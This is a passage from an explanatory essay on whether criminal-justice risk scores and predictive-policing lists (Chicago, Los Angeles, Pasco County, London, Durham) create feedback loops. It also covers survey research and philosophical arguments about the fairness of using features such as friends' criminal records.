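A contact card is an officer's note of a stop or conversation. The rise in cards is the strongest evidence that the list changed how police behaved, although officers may also have become more likely to record encounters with listed people.

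The rise in shooting arrests fits the recording route. Police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked at people on the list as possible suspects. If so, the list led to arrests without leading to shootings. Saunders and colleagues found no sign of a surge in violence by listed people in their interviews or in the meetings they observed. Extra contact with police, which might have provoked people, did not explain the arrests either. The researchers tried to check whether the shootings took place after the list came out, but the police data included dates for only five of the nine. They concluded that the list was unlikely to have backfired, but they couldn't rule it out.

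The figure of 2.88 rests on nine people from the list and five from the matched group. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent range of about 1.2 to 6.7. A simpler explanation is also that the listed people were more dangerous to begin with. Staff chose whom to list partly from the department's intelligence, which the researchers couldn't use to match the groups.

The first version of the list had little chance of creating a feedback loop. According to the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), Hollywood told a workshop that the department never updated the list during the programme. Contact cards did not count towards the score, and arrests did not clearly rise.

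Later versions could more easily have produced a loop. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the department scored everyone it had arrested at least once in the previous four years, which came to 399,412 people by July 2018. The fifth version counted gang affiliation, being the victim of a shooting or serious assault, and arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, but no longer counted co-arrests. In the workshop record, however, Hollywood described the final version as adjusting people's points according to their co-arrest links.

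These scores counted arrests that had not led to a conviction. They also helped to decide who received a "custom notification", a visit in which police warned people about the consequences of crime and offered to connect them with social services. People who had received one could face harsher charges at their next arrest, and so perhaps end up with a longer record. In principle, this sequence from arrest to score to notification to harsher charge is a feedback loop, but the inspector general did not count how many people went through it. The score was also one of ten possible criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders.

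The department neglected to update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, which interrupted the loop because new arrests could not change anyone's score. It ended the programme on 1 November 2019.

*Patrolling the Future* (Jiao, 2020) compared people arrested on either side of the boundary of the district where police first tried the notifications. People eligible for the list were 2.07 times as likely to be found not guilty of all charges. We would expect this if police arrested listed people on weaker evidence. But the study is an undergraduate thesis about a single district, and courts or officers on the two sides of the boundary may have differed in other ways.

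### A point for every stop in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department's Operation LASER used a scoring system that created a loop. To draw up a list of "chronic offenders", the department gave people five points each for a violent crime on their record, known gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on probation or parole. This identified too many people to be useful, so the department added one point for every contact with police. Officers then received bulletins about the people with the most points, with instructions to find, stop and question them, and each stop could add another point.

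The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who did fieldwork with the department, pointed out at the National Academies workshop that each stop raised a person's score and so made another stop more likely. Suppose Ben and Carl are both on probation and have an old handgun arrest, so each has 10 points. An officer happens to stop Ben, who now has 11 points and moves above Carl on the list. After six stops Ben has 16 points, more than someone who meets three of the four serious criteria, though neither he nor Carl has done anything new. This real scoring rule works like Laufer's urn model, except that the old points stay fixed and only the stops accumulate.

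This is the clearest documented case of the recording route, because the rule itself shows that the loop existed. The rule doesn't show how large the effect was, which depends on how many stops officers made because of the bulletins. *Targeted* (McGrory and Bedi, 2020) reports that an inspector general's review found that half of the 637 people in the database had at most one arrest for violent crime. Stops and other minor contacts could have pushed people up the list, but so could gang affiliation and probation. The department stopped using the scores in August 2018 and later ended the whole operation.

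### Repeated visits in Pasco County

McGrory and Bedi investigated a programme in Pasco County, Florida, for the *Tampa Bay Times*. The sheriff's office gave people points for each arrest, even if prosecutors later dropped the charges, and for being a suspect. Scores also rose if someone missed a court date, violated probation or appeared in five or more police reports, including as a witness or victim. Every three months a computer produced a pool of names, and analysts picked about 100 "prolific offenders" by hand. They also chose, without published criteria, a "Top 5" whom they considered central to criminal networks.

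Deputies then visited these people repeatedly, making more than 12,500 checks between September 2015 and the investigation's publication in September 2020. Almost 1,000 people had been on the list, at least a tenth of them under 18. Rio Wojtecki, aged 15, had been arrested once, for stealing motorized bicycles. Deputies went to his home at least 21 times in about four months and mostly asked about his friends. The sheriff's office said he was a Top 5 offender because of his "criminal network and associations". Deputies also recorded information about the friends and relatives of the people they visited.

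The visits led to new arrests, some of them of relatives. When deputies came to ask 14-year-old Da'Marion Allen about a car theft, they arrested his grandmother, his uncle and another relative after a confrontation. All three said they had never been arrested before and denied doing anything wrong. Deputies also arrested Robert Jones, the father of a listed teenager, three times in just over three months. A former corporal explained the first arrest by saying that his team "couldn't get the kids". The charges from the first and third arrests led to no conviction. In FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*, Jones later gave a higher count of his own arrests, saying that he was arrested six times and his son 16 times in a single year.

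In the 2018 example about friends' records, Ben's longer sentence gave none of his friends a new record, but in Pasco, police attention to one person led to first arrests among the people around him. This happened partly through recording, since officers looked for offences they would have ignored elsewhere, such as long grass or missing house numbers. Other charges, such as resisting an officer, can only arise if an officer is there. The new records are real, and so is some of the conduct, but neither would exist without the police visits.

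Tammy Heilman's case adds a financial link to the chain. Deputies first arrested her after she refused to answer questions about a dirt bike they thought her 16-year-old son had bought with stolen money. After a second arrest, she spent 76 days in jail and took a plea deal that left her with a felony conviction. She said she had been unable to find work in the two years since then. If one of her children ever answers the COMPAS questionnaire truthfully, the answers will include their mother's arrests and time in jail. Her youngest son later became a target after several arrests, but the reporting doesn't show whether the visits had anything to do with his offending.

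Fines could also lead to arrest. Deputies issued tickets for code violations, and one mother had to pay $2,500 for keeping five chickens. The former corporal said people who did not pay sometimes ended up with a warrant against them. For someone already on the list, missing a hearing over a ticket would also raise their score.

The sheriff's office defended the programme by pointing to a fall in burglaries, thefts and car thefts since 2011. McGrory and Bedi undermined this claim by finding that property crime had fallen by a similar amount in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby. They also found that violent crime had risen only in Pasco, but this is weak evidence that the programme did harm, because violent crime in a county of half a million people can rise for many reasons unconnected with a list of 100 people.

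Not everyone on the list got into more trouble. Dalanea Taylor was arrested 14 times before she turned 17 and went to prison. Nine months after her release she had not been arrested again, although deputies kept visiting and told a family friend that they would continue for a couple of years. Two of the 21 families the reporters interviewed about the visits said they appreciated the deputies' help with their teenagers.

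Taylor, Jones, Heilman and Darlene Deegan sued the sheriff in March 2021. The judge dismissed their claim that the programme denied them equal protection of the law, ruling that they did not belong to a specially protected class and that there is no fundamental right "to be free from arrest", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*. The other claims went forward. In 2023 the sheriff's office told the court it was phasing out the list, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024).

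The case settled in December 2024, just before trial. The sheriff admitted that the checks had gone beyond what the law allows a visitor at someone's door, had interfered with family relationships and had violated the plaintiffs' right to due process. He paid a six-figure sum and promised never to restart the programme. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers, quotes an email in which a deputy described the aim as making people "move away or go to prison". Another deputy's performance review listed helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses as an achievement. The poverty route depends on losses like eviction, but nobody has followed those tenants to see whether they offended more afterwards.

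### London's Gangs Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots to identify people at risk of committing gang crime or being a victim of it. It held alleged gang members' names, birth dates and home addresses, with intelligence about whether they carried knives or used guns. Police could therefore list someone for alleged gang ties without a conviction for violence.

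The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began investigating the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix in October 2017, after Amnesty International raised concerns. It issued an enforcement notice in November 2018, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO finds Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix seriously breaches data protection laws*. The regulator found that the Matrix did not distinguish offenders from victims and that the police shared too much of it with other organizations (IAPP's *ICO finds MPS use of Gangs Matrix violates data protection laws*). It also found that some boroughs kept informal lists of people they had removed from the Matrix and continued to monitor them.

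The failure to separate victims from offenders matters for the recording route. If police list a boy because a gang attacked him, and then stop him more often because he is on the list, they are more likely to find him with a knife or a little cannabis. He then has an arrest that an unlisted boy with the same habits would have avoided. The informal lists would prolong this, because police sometimes kept watching people after they left the Matrix. But the regulator was investigating breaches of data protection law, and it did not measure whether police stopped or arrested listed people more often than similar people who were not listed.

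The police removed 374 names after the notice but maintained that the Matrix had "saved lives", according to BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. In 2022 they settled a legal challenge by the campaign group Liberty and accepted that they had run the Matrix unlawfully. They stopped using it in February 2024.

### A postcode in Durham

The police force in Durham, in north-east England, used a tool closer to the ones in American courts. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), built by experts at the University of Cambridge, sorted people in custody into low, moderate and high risk of offending over the next two years. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018), by Oswald, Grace and colleagues, two of whom came from the force and the university, describes how it worked. HART learned from about 104,000 cases between 2008 and 2012 and used 34 features, most of them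 about the person's own criminal history. People with a moderate score could join Checkpoint, a programme designed to reduce reoffending without a prosecution.

Two of the features came from the suspect's postcode. One used Mosaic, a product of the credit company Experian that sorts households into types. Its labels included "Crowded Kaleidoscope", for multicultural families in overcrowded flats, according to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*.

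The developers raised the possibility of a feedback loop in a passage that appears in Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that if police concentrated on the highest-risk postcodes, they would arrest more people there, and those arrests would go into the data for later versions of the tool, leading to "an ever-deepening cycle of increased police attention". They planned to remove one of the two postcode features when they updated the tool. Durham dropped the Mosaic data within three weeks of the campaign group's exposé in 2018, as Big Brother Watch (2019) learned through a freedom of information request. The force later stopped using HART.

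The developers worry about the recording route, as in the models of police patrols. HART could have set off that loop only if officers had used its forecasts to decide where to patrol, but its stated purpose was to help custody officers decide what to do with someone already under arrest. A loop could instead run through custody decisions. Two people with the same record might get different scores because of their postcodes, and the one with the high score would be prosecuted while the other went to Checkpoint. If prosecution made reoffending more likely, or Checkpoint made it less likely, arrests would rise in the postcode that had raised the score, and the next version of the tool would give that postcode more weight.

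Nobody has shown that either loop happened. HART's influence on decisions was also uncertain, since officers kept their discretion and their own forecasts matched HART's only 55.5 per cent of the time. When researchers later checked the forecasts for people who had come into custody in 2016 and 2017, HART had been right in 53.8 per cent of cases and the officers in 52.2 per cent, according to Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. With so small an advantage, it is hard to argue that including the postcode was worth even a modest risk of feedback, though the figures don't isolate the postcode's contribution.

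### Dutch lists and a British homicide project

Amsterdam's Top600, which began in 2011, was a list of people with repeated arrests for crimes such as robbery and burglary. Police, prosecutors and social services gave them close attention, and the city tried to stop their younger siblings from following them into crime. A Dutch police tool called ProKid scored children under 12, partly from police records about the people they lived with.

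Here, a sibling's record leads officials to pay attention to a child who may have done nothing. Extra police visits might lead to a first arrest, as in Pasco, while a place in school or help for a struggling parent might prevent one. Only a comparison with similar siblings whom officials left alone could show which effect was larger.

In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a UK Ministry of Justice project to predict which people with convictions were most likely to kill. The ministry said the work was for research only. As long as that is true, the scores don't change how anyone is treated, so there is no loop. A loop could begin if probation officers started to act on the predictions.

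### What the cases add to each route

The table sets out how treatment could raise a later score in each system, and what the evidence shows.

| System | How treatment could raise a later score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2013 list | More arrests in company | More recorded contact, and more arrests for shootings |
| Chicago, later versions | Any new arrest for violence, weapons or drugs | Path exists in the rules, but scores went stale |
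| Los Angeles | One point per police contact | Loop in the scoring rule, size unknown |
| Pasco County | Arrests, suspicion, missed court dates | New arrests during checks, including relatives' |
| London | More intelligence about associates | Monitoring outlasted removal, effect unmeasured |
| Durham | More arrests in some postcodes | Risk only |

The recording route has the most support. Chicago is the only case with a comparison group, and the increase in contact there is statistically clear. Los Angeles and Pasco show how such contact can feed back into a score. For the social route, Pasco provides examples of relatives with new records, but nobody knows how many of the thousands of checks ended with a relative's arrest, or how many of those relatives would have been arrested anyway. The only evidence for the poverty route is individual accounts of fines, evictions and lost work.

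None of the cases shows that a score made people commit more crime in the ordinary sense, but this isn't strong evidence that scores never do. In Chicago, for example, the estimated effect of being on the list on the risk of being shot has a 95 per cent range from about 0.4 to 1.7 times, so the list could have cut the risk by more than half or raised it by about 70 per cent without the study detecting it. In the other cities, nobody compared people on the list with similar people off it.

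The cases also came to light because something had gone wrong. Reporters and lawyers look for families with grievances, so a force whose list helped people would attract less of their attention. At the National Academies workshop, Hollywood said there were examples of such programmes going wrong and little or no evidence about any that had gone well. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how often a loop occurs, though a single scoring rule like the one in Los Angeles is enough to show that it can.

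The police systems are an even weaker guide to court tools. A police list can send an officer to someone's door the same evening, while a bail score affects one decision and may not be used again for years. The police systems also mixed connections with arrests, gang labels and officers' judgement, and only Chicago's first version shows what a feature about associates contributed on its own. That version scored people only on their connections and clearly led to more contact with police, but the department ran the list once and never used its consequences to compute another.

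## Do people judge a feature unfair because it feeds a cycle?

Whether people object to a loop is a separate question from whether the loop exists. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, who gave the example about friends' records, wanted to know whether a belief in vicious cycles helps explain why people call some features unfair.

### The 2018 survey

In September and October 2017, the researchers surveyed 576 people in the United States. Of these, 196 were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A survey company supplied the other 380, roughly matched to the census by sex, education and politics. The researchers used both samples because Mechanical Turk workers tend to give better answers, but 57 per cent of those surveyed were liberal and only 17 per cent conservative.

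Respondents read that judges in Broward County, Florida, had started using a computer program to help decide whom to release on bail. For each of ten features from the COMPAS questionnaire, they read that the program used this kind of information and saw a sample question. For "criminal history: family and friends", the question was how many of the defendant's friends had ever been arrested. Respondents rated how far they agreed that it was fair to use the information, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They used the same scale to rate whether the information had each of the eight properties, including whether using it "can cause a vicious cycle".

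The table shows the Mechanical Turk workers' ratings. People who chose 4, the neutral answer, are in neither of the last two columns.

| Feature | Average rating | Called it unfair | Called it fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 6.38 | 3% | 95% |
| Defendant's own criminal history | 6.37 | 3% | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 4.84 | 24% | 68% |
| Stability of job and home | 4.49 | 29% | 62% |
| Personality | 3.87 | 44% | 46% |
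| Criminal attitudes | 3.63 | 51% | 40% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 3.14 | 64% | 30% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 2.78 | 67% | 26% |
| Social life and free time | 2.70 | 70% | 23% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 2.70 | 71% | 21% |

The census-matched group ranked the features similarly, though its members agreed with each other less and were more inclined to call a feature fair.

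Most people objected to the questions about friends and neighbourhood. But they objected slightly more to questions about school grades and feeling left out, so their objections don't by themselves show that they were worried about a cycle. They had almost no objection to the defendant's own record, where the evidence of a cycle in the courts is most direct. Most also accepted the use of job and housing problems, although a few days in jail can cause both.

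### How much a belief in a cycle counts

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used a logistic regression to estimate how much each of eight properties affected whether people called a feature fair. The odds that a person calls a feature fair are the chance that they do divided by the chance that they don't. Each one-point increase in a person's rating for the vicious cycle multiplied these odds by an estimated 0.84, with their ratings of the other seven properties held constant.

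For someone who is equally likely to call a feature fair or not, the last column of the table shows the chance that they would call it fair after a one-point rise in each property.

| Property | Odds multiplied by | 95% interval | New chance of "fair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the decision | 2.47 | 2.32–2.63 | 71% |
| Causes the outcome | 1.29 | 1.21–1.37 | 56% |
| Reliable | 1.27 | 1.20–1.35 | 56% |
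| Person can choose it | 1.18 | 1.13–1.25 | 54% |
| Caused by membership of a protected group | 1.03 | 0.96–1.09 | 51% |
| Causes disparity between groups | 0.95 | 0.89–1.02 | 49% |
| Private | 0.95 | 0.90–1.00 | 49% |
| Causes a vicious cycle | 0.84 | 0.79–0.90 | 46% |

Concern about cycles therefore has a real but secondary effect on whether people judge a feature fair. It counts against a feature about as much as the person's ability to choose the feature counts in favour. The effect is substantial over the whole scale. If one person strongly disagrees that a feature can cause a cycle and another strongly agrees, the second person's odds of judging it fair are 0.84⁶ ≈ 0.35 times the first's, which would lower a 50 per cent chance of a fair verdict to 26 per cent. But a one-point increase in relevance outweighs a five-point increase in concern about a cycle.

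The two properties related to discrimination had no statistically significant effect. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues took this as a sign that public concern about fairness goes well beyond discrimination, the focus of most earlier research on fair algorithms.

Respondents in a pilot survey picked their reasons from a list, choosing relevance in 74 per cent of their answers and each of the other properties in at least 15 per cent. Because the list included the vicious cycle, the survey doesn't show how many would have thought of it on their own.

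### Could better data end the disagreement?

The model correctly predicted 88 per cent of the Mechanical Turk workers' verdicts from their ratings of the eight properties, and 87 per cent of the census-matched group's. Because the model gave everyone the same weights, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people reason from a feature's properties to a verdict in much the same way. But people disagree about the properties, especially about what causes what. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), agreement about whether a feature can cause a vicious cycle was below 0.5 for all ten features.

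The researchers hoped that objective data could settle such questions. If research showed whether using friends' records causes a cycle, people could apply their shared reasoning to the result and agree on whether using the records is fair.

One problem with this is that researchers disagree about the causes too, as the conflicting results from Norway and Pittsburgh show. Another is that friends' records may cause a vicious cycle in one county but not in another.

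Even proof that a feature does or doesn't feed a cycle might change few people's judgments of its fairness. Suppose someone is neutral on whether using friends' records causes a cycle and has a 1 in 3 chance of accepting their use, roughly the share of Mechanical Turk workers who didn't call it unfair. If the model's weights reflect cause and effect, proof that there is no cycle would raise that chance to about 46 per cent and proof that there is one would lower it to about 23 per cent, so this person would probably object either way.

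People also differ in how readily they call features fair. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 Americans about eight features from the Broward County data, such as prior offences, juvenile crimes, age and race. Average fairness ratings were 0.24 points higher for each step towards conservative on a five-step scale from very liberal to very conservative, or about one point between the extremes. People across the political spectrum still ranked the features in nearly the same order.

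The researchers connect this to earlier findings that conservatives tend to explain crime and poverty by individual responsibility and liberals by social conditions. Someone who thinks in terms of social conditions may also be quicker to see a vicious cycle. If so, changing people's minds with new data would mean overcoming their political outlook as well as their lack of information. But the survey had no question about cycles, so this is a guess.

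In the same study, people who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than other people did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. They may have seen how an old record keeps affecting someone, or they may have had a bad experience of the courts. Only about 48 of the 329 respondents had been to a hearing, and the survey didn't collect their reasons.

Researchers can show people data about features when asking them to judge fairness. In *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning* (2019), van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues gave 90 online workers graphs of how features such as age, race and prior charges were related to reoffending. The workers judged whether a model should use each feature, either alone or after discussion in groups of three. More diverse groups agreed more with the overall majority, and people changed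 their minds more often in groups with an appointed leader than in groups without one.

These graphs couldn't have helped anyone judge whether a feature feeds a cycle, because a graph can show that people with more prior charges reoffend more often, but not whether earlier punishment is part of the reason. The data Grgić-Hlača and colleagues hoped for would have to show what happens to people when a court uses the feature and when it doesn't.

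### Is it mostly about accuracy?

*The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (Albach, 2021), a thesis based on joint work with James Wright, is the clearest challenge to the idea that people care about cycles. Albach repeated the survey for bail and extended it to decisions about child protection, hospital care, insurance rates, loans and unemployment aid. In the main survey, 485 Mechanical Turk workers each answered questions about one kind of decision.

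Whether a feature feeds a vicious cycle had no statistically significant weight in any of the six settings. Only relevance mattered consistently, though whether a feature causes the outcome also mattered for bail and hospital care.

The bail result alone is weak evidence against the 2018 finding. Albach had only about 80 people for each kind of decision, compared with 576 in the 2018 study. By a rough calculation, a sample of 80 has about an even chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.84. Chance is a less likely explanation for finding no effect in any of the six kinds of decision. But people may care about cycles when judging bail and not when judging insurance.

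Albach also found that relevance alone usually predicted people's verdicts better than the other seven properties together, and that this was also true of the 2018 data. This may be because people use "relevant" to mean "fair", or because they take it to mean that the feature makes decisions more accurate. To find out, Albach ran the survey again with 585 people, replacing the statement about relevance with one about whether the feature would increase accuracy. The new survey predicted verdicts less well for most kinds of decision, which suggests that some people had used "relevant" to mean "fair". But accuracy was still usually a better predictor than all the other properties combined.

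If "relevant" partly means "fair", the 2018 weight of 2.47 on relevance is too high, because the model is partly predicting people's fairness judgments from those same judgments. The weight on the vicious cycle might then be too low, since people who object to a feature because of a cycle may also call it irrelevant, and their objection would be counted under relevance. Albach tested a version of this by leaving relevance out of a third survey, of 592 people. The weights on reliability and on causing the outcome rose for most kinds of decision, but Albach reports no such rise for the vicious cycle.

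If people mainly want accurate decisions, they may approve of a feature because a cycle has made it predictive. In the blue-hair example, courts' harshness towards people with blue hair made hair colour a good predictor of reoffending. A respondent who learned only that hair colour improved predictions would have a reason to call it fair.

But people don't accept every feature that improves a prediction. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) asked 234 Americans which features a tool for predicting reoffending should use. Criminal history was supported by 91.5 per cent, age by 35.5 per cent, sex by 17.5 per cent and race by 6 per cent. Rearrest rates differ between Black and white defendants, so using race could make a tool more accurate, yet almost everyone rejected it. Some participants defended using age, saying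 that younger people have more years left to commit crimes. The researchers did not ask about friends or neighbourhoods.

### What respondents thought they were rating

The survey used the phrase "vicious cycle" without explaining it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues meant a pattern that traps people in riskier and riskier behaviour. One respondent might have thought of a defendant who loses a job in jail and then steals, and another of police who keep returning to the same street. A third might have meant only that the decision seemed harsh. Before the survey, the researchers asked five people to think aloud while answering the questions, and revised the questions until no new problems came up. This would catch a confusing question, but it could easily miss one that seemed clear to everyone and meant different things to different people.

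Respondents also only had to say whether using a feature *can* cause a cycle, so someone who thinks this happens once in a thousand cases could agree as strongly as someone who thinks it happens in most.

The survey combined the records of family and friends into a single feature, although its sample question was only about friends. People partly choose their friends but not their parents, so a respondent who objected to using a father's record might have accepted a question about friends. The evidence of a cycle also differs between parents and friends. The rating of 2.78 is for the combined feature, so we can't tell from it what people thought of using friends' records alone.

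The bail scenario asked people to imagine a cycle that starts with a few days or weeks in jail, while the researchers' own example was about longer prison terms. Given the evidence on pretrial detention, it is sensible to look for a cycle there. But respondents weren't told how detention affects people, and those who thought of it as a short wait for trial had little reason to expect a cycle.

### Which comes first, the reasons or the verdict?

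Someone who dislikes a question about friends may immediately decide that using it is unfair, and then agree with any criticism the survey offers, including that the question feeds a cycle. The regression would show a link between believing that a feature feeds a cycle and judging it unfair, even if that belief played no part in the judgment.

As a precaution, the researchers randomly varied whether people rated a feature's fairness before or after its properties. They also ran a pilot survey that asked only about the properties. Its ratings were very similar to those in the main survey, so asking about fairness did not noticeably change the overall pattern. But even without a fairness question, people in the pilot could have disliked a feature, and that dislike could have influenced every rating they gave it.

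A better test is to tell people about a consequence and see whether their judgement changes. In an earlier questionnaire, the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems asked people whether it was fair to use each of nine features, such as age and prior offences. It then asked whether using the feature would be fair if it made Black people more likely than white people to get a high score, and whether it would be fair if it made predictions more accurate. According to Albach, people rated every feature as notably less fair if it increased the disparity and slightly fairer if it increased accuracy.

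This differs from the 2018 regression, in which causing disparity between groups had no significant effect. The two results are compatible if people care about disparity but are bad at guessing which features cause it. Their ratings would then be mostly noise when they have to guess, and the concern would show up only when the survey tells them which features cause disparity.

Learning about consequences can also make people more accepting of a feature. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a research review, describes a study in which people generally opposed using race and gender in pretrial risk assessment. Support rose substantially once they learned that using these features could improve outcomes for minority groups.

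The same may be true of vicious cycles. People disagreed a great deal about which features cause them, so 0.84 may understate how much they would mind a cycle they knew to be real. Neither experiment told respondents about a cycle. Researchers could randomly assign one group to read a short account of how detaining a defendant harmed that person's friends, and a second group to read nothing, then ask everyone whether a court should use friends' records. A third group could read that the friends got into less trouble, as happened in Norway. If answers hardly differed between the groups, people's objections to the question about friends would have little to do with a cycle.

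## Is it wrong to use a feature that feeds a cycle?

Most people in the 2018 survey said that using friends' records was unfair, but a majority can be wrong about what is fair. Lawyers and philosophers have given several reasons why using such a feature might be wrong, and only some of them depend on a vicious cycle.

### One difference between two defendants

Police arrest Ben and Carl on the same day for the same offence. They are the same age, have the same criminal record and match in everything else the court considers. The county's risk assessment tool includes a question about how many of their friends have ever been arrested. Both answer truthfully, Ben with "most" and Carl with "none". The answers put Ben just above the cutoff for detention and Carl just below it, so the judge keeps Ben in jail until his trial and sends Carl home.

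The case is invented, and its tool is more like the LSI-R than COMPAS.

### The case for detaining Ben

The judge's defence is that people like Ben are more dangerous, mostly to their own neighbours. Suppose the court sees 1,000 defendants like Ben and 1,000 like Carl each year, and the jail has room for 1,000. If released, 20% of those like Ben would commit an offence before trial, compared with 12% of those like Carl. Ben's group all live in a poor neighbourhood, Carl's group all live in a richer one, and people offend close to home. A court that ignores friends' records can't tell the groups apart, so it detains half of each.

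| | Detained, Ben's area | Detained, Carl's area | Offences, Ben's area | Offences, Carl's area | All offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court counts friends' records | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Court ignores them | 500 | 500 | 100 | 60 | 160 |

Ignoring the records leads to 40 more offences with the same number of people detained. To keep offences at 120 without the feature, the court would have to detain 1,250 people. So accurate information can reduce crime, or reduce detention without adding to crime.

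Ignoring friends' records also shifts harm to Ben's neighbours, who suffer 100 more offences, while Carl's neighbours suffer 60 fewer. A court that ignores these records to avoid burdening poor defendants therefore harms poor victims. The same may be true of race. Huq (2019) notes in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* that most crime in the United States is between people of the same race, and that Black men are more likely than white men to be victims of serious crimes such as murder.

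A defender can add that the tool treats the two groups fairly. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that a statistical procedure does not discriminate if its predictions are equally reliable for each group, and that who ends up with what is a separate question of distributive justice. On this view, the tool does not discriminate if Black and white defendants with high scores reoffend at the same rate. But predictions can be equally reliable for both groups even when they are self-fulfilling.

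The safety argument is stronger the more friends' records add to what the court already knows. An 8-point gap between otherwise identical defendants is a generous assumption. *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (Jorgensen 2021) cites a study by Dressel and Farid in which a simple model using only age and number of past convictions predicted new arrests at least as well as COMPAS. If the true gap were 1 point, counting friends' records would prevent 5 offences instead of 40. And if the gap exists only because police are more likely to catch people like Ben, counting friends' records would help predict arrests without preventing any additional crime.

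### Harm that comes after the detention

Someone who makes the vicious-cycle argument can accept all the figures in the table but object that they leave out later effects. On this forward-looking view, detaining Ben is wrong because of the crime and poverty it will later cause.

Suppose every 100 detentions lead to 10 further offences after release. Detaining 1,000 people then leads to 100 later offences, whether or not the court counts friends' records. Those offences are a reason to detain fewer people, but not to drop the feature. Counting the records moves 500 detentions from Carl's group to Ben's, and every 100 moved prevent 8 offences before trial on average. The feature does net harm only if detaining 100 people like Ben, rather than 100 like Carl, leads to more than 8 additional offences after release.

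Such a difference is possible, because more of Ben's friends may be involved in crime. If jail makes him worse, more people around him might follow. But if custody improves people, as it seems to in Norway, the improvement spreads through the same friendships, and there is more reason to detain Ben than Carl.

The objection is stronger when the jail has spare room and using the feature increases the number of people detained. Suppose the court detains anyone with a predicted risk above 18 per cent. If it ignores friends' records, everyone's predicted risk is 16 per cent and the court releases them all. If it uses those records, it detains all 1,000 people like Ben and prevents 200 offences before trial. But if every 100 detentions lead to 20 later offences, they also cause 200 offences afterwards, so the court has jailed 1,000 people without reducing crime. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found that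 these two effects roughly offset each other in Philadelphia and Miami.

This objection depends on evidence that detention causes later crime or poverty. Someone who relies on the objection alone would have to accept Ben's detention if research showed that it had neither effect, and might even have to welcome it if research showed that jail reformed him.

### Adding to an old wrong

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman looks instead at how a person came to have the feature. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) draws on a 1969 case in which a US appeals court prohibited a seniority system that effectively kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. The court reasoned that an employer who used such a system carried past discrimination into the present. Hellman develops this into a general duty to avoid compounding injustice.

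In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) argues that someone breaks this duty when they make the harm of an earlier injustice worse by taking the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting. In one example, Amy's partner abuses her. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that wants accurate prices will charge Amy more because of the abuse. In another, an employer turns down Aliyah because she lacks the right skills, and she lacks them because the state gave her school an unjustly small share of resources. Hellman holds that the employer bears some responsibility for deepening the injustice, even though it is thinking about Aliyah's skills and not her school.

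The duty applies to Ben even without a cycle. If jail had no effect on his later behaviour, the judge would still be using the results of an injustice to make things worse for him now.

Injustice could have affected Ben's answer in two ways. Police may have arrested his friends for things that Carl's friends did unnoticed, in which case the answer overstates his risk. Better data would help, so a defender of the tool can agree that this is a problem. Or Ben's friends may really have committed more crimes because they grew up with bad schools and no jobs. Then the answer is accurate, and better data would still count against him. Hellman thinks that accurate data can compound injustice too, though most critics of biased data have concentrated on inaccuracy. The published version of the paper, Hellman (2024), keeps this distinction.

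The duty fits friends' records less well than Amy's case, because it isn't clear that anyone has wronged Ben. If police arrested his friends unjustly, the friends are the victims. Ben may also be a victim if the state unjustly neglected the neighbourhood where he grew up, but many steps separate that injustice from his answer, and Hellman limits the duty to immediate effects. The closest case in the paper is Brett, a prisoner up for parole whose father and older brother are also in prison. Data suggest that crime in the family predicts reoffending. Hellman uses his case to ask whether courts should also avoid compounding misfortune, meaning harm that doesn't result from a wrong. She thinks this may be right but doesn't commit to it.

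A judge can't know exactly why Ben's friends have records. Hellman answers that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the duty is weaker when an injustice is less likely to be the cause.

Other reasons can also outweigh the duty. Someone may leave an abusive partner, even if the partner is violent because of childhood abuse and leaving adds to the partner's suffering. Similarly, the judge could detain Ben if releasing him would put other people in serious danger. Hellman accepts that the duty may make a difference only in close cases. But Ben's case is close, since his friends' records alone moved him across the cutoff.

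In Amy's case, Hellman suggests that insurers could charge every customer slightly more, and that a law could require all insurers to do so. Courts can't divide the harm from ignoring Ben's friends into such small shares. In the earlier example, ignoring the records puts 500 people like Carl in jail, and particular people become victims of the 40 extra offences.

### Does the history matter?

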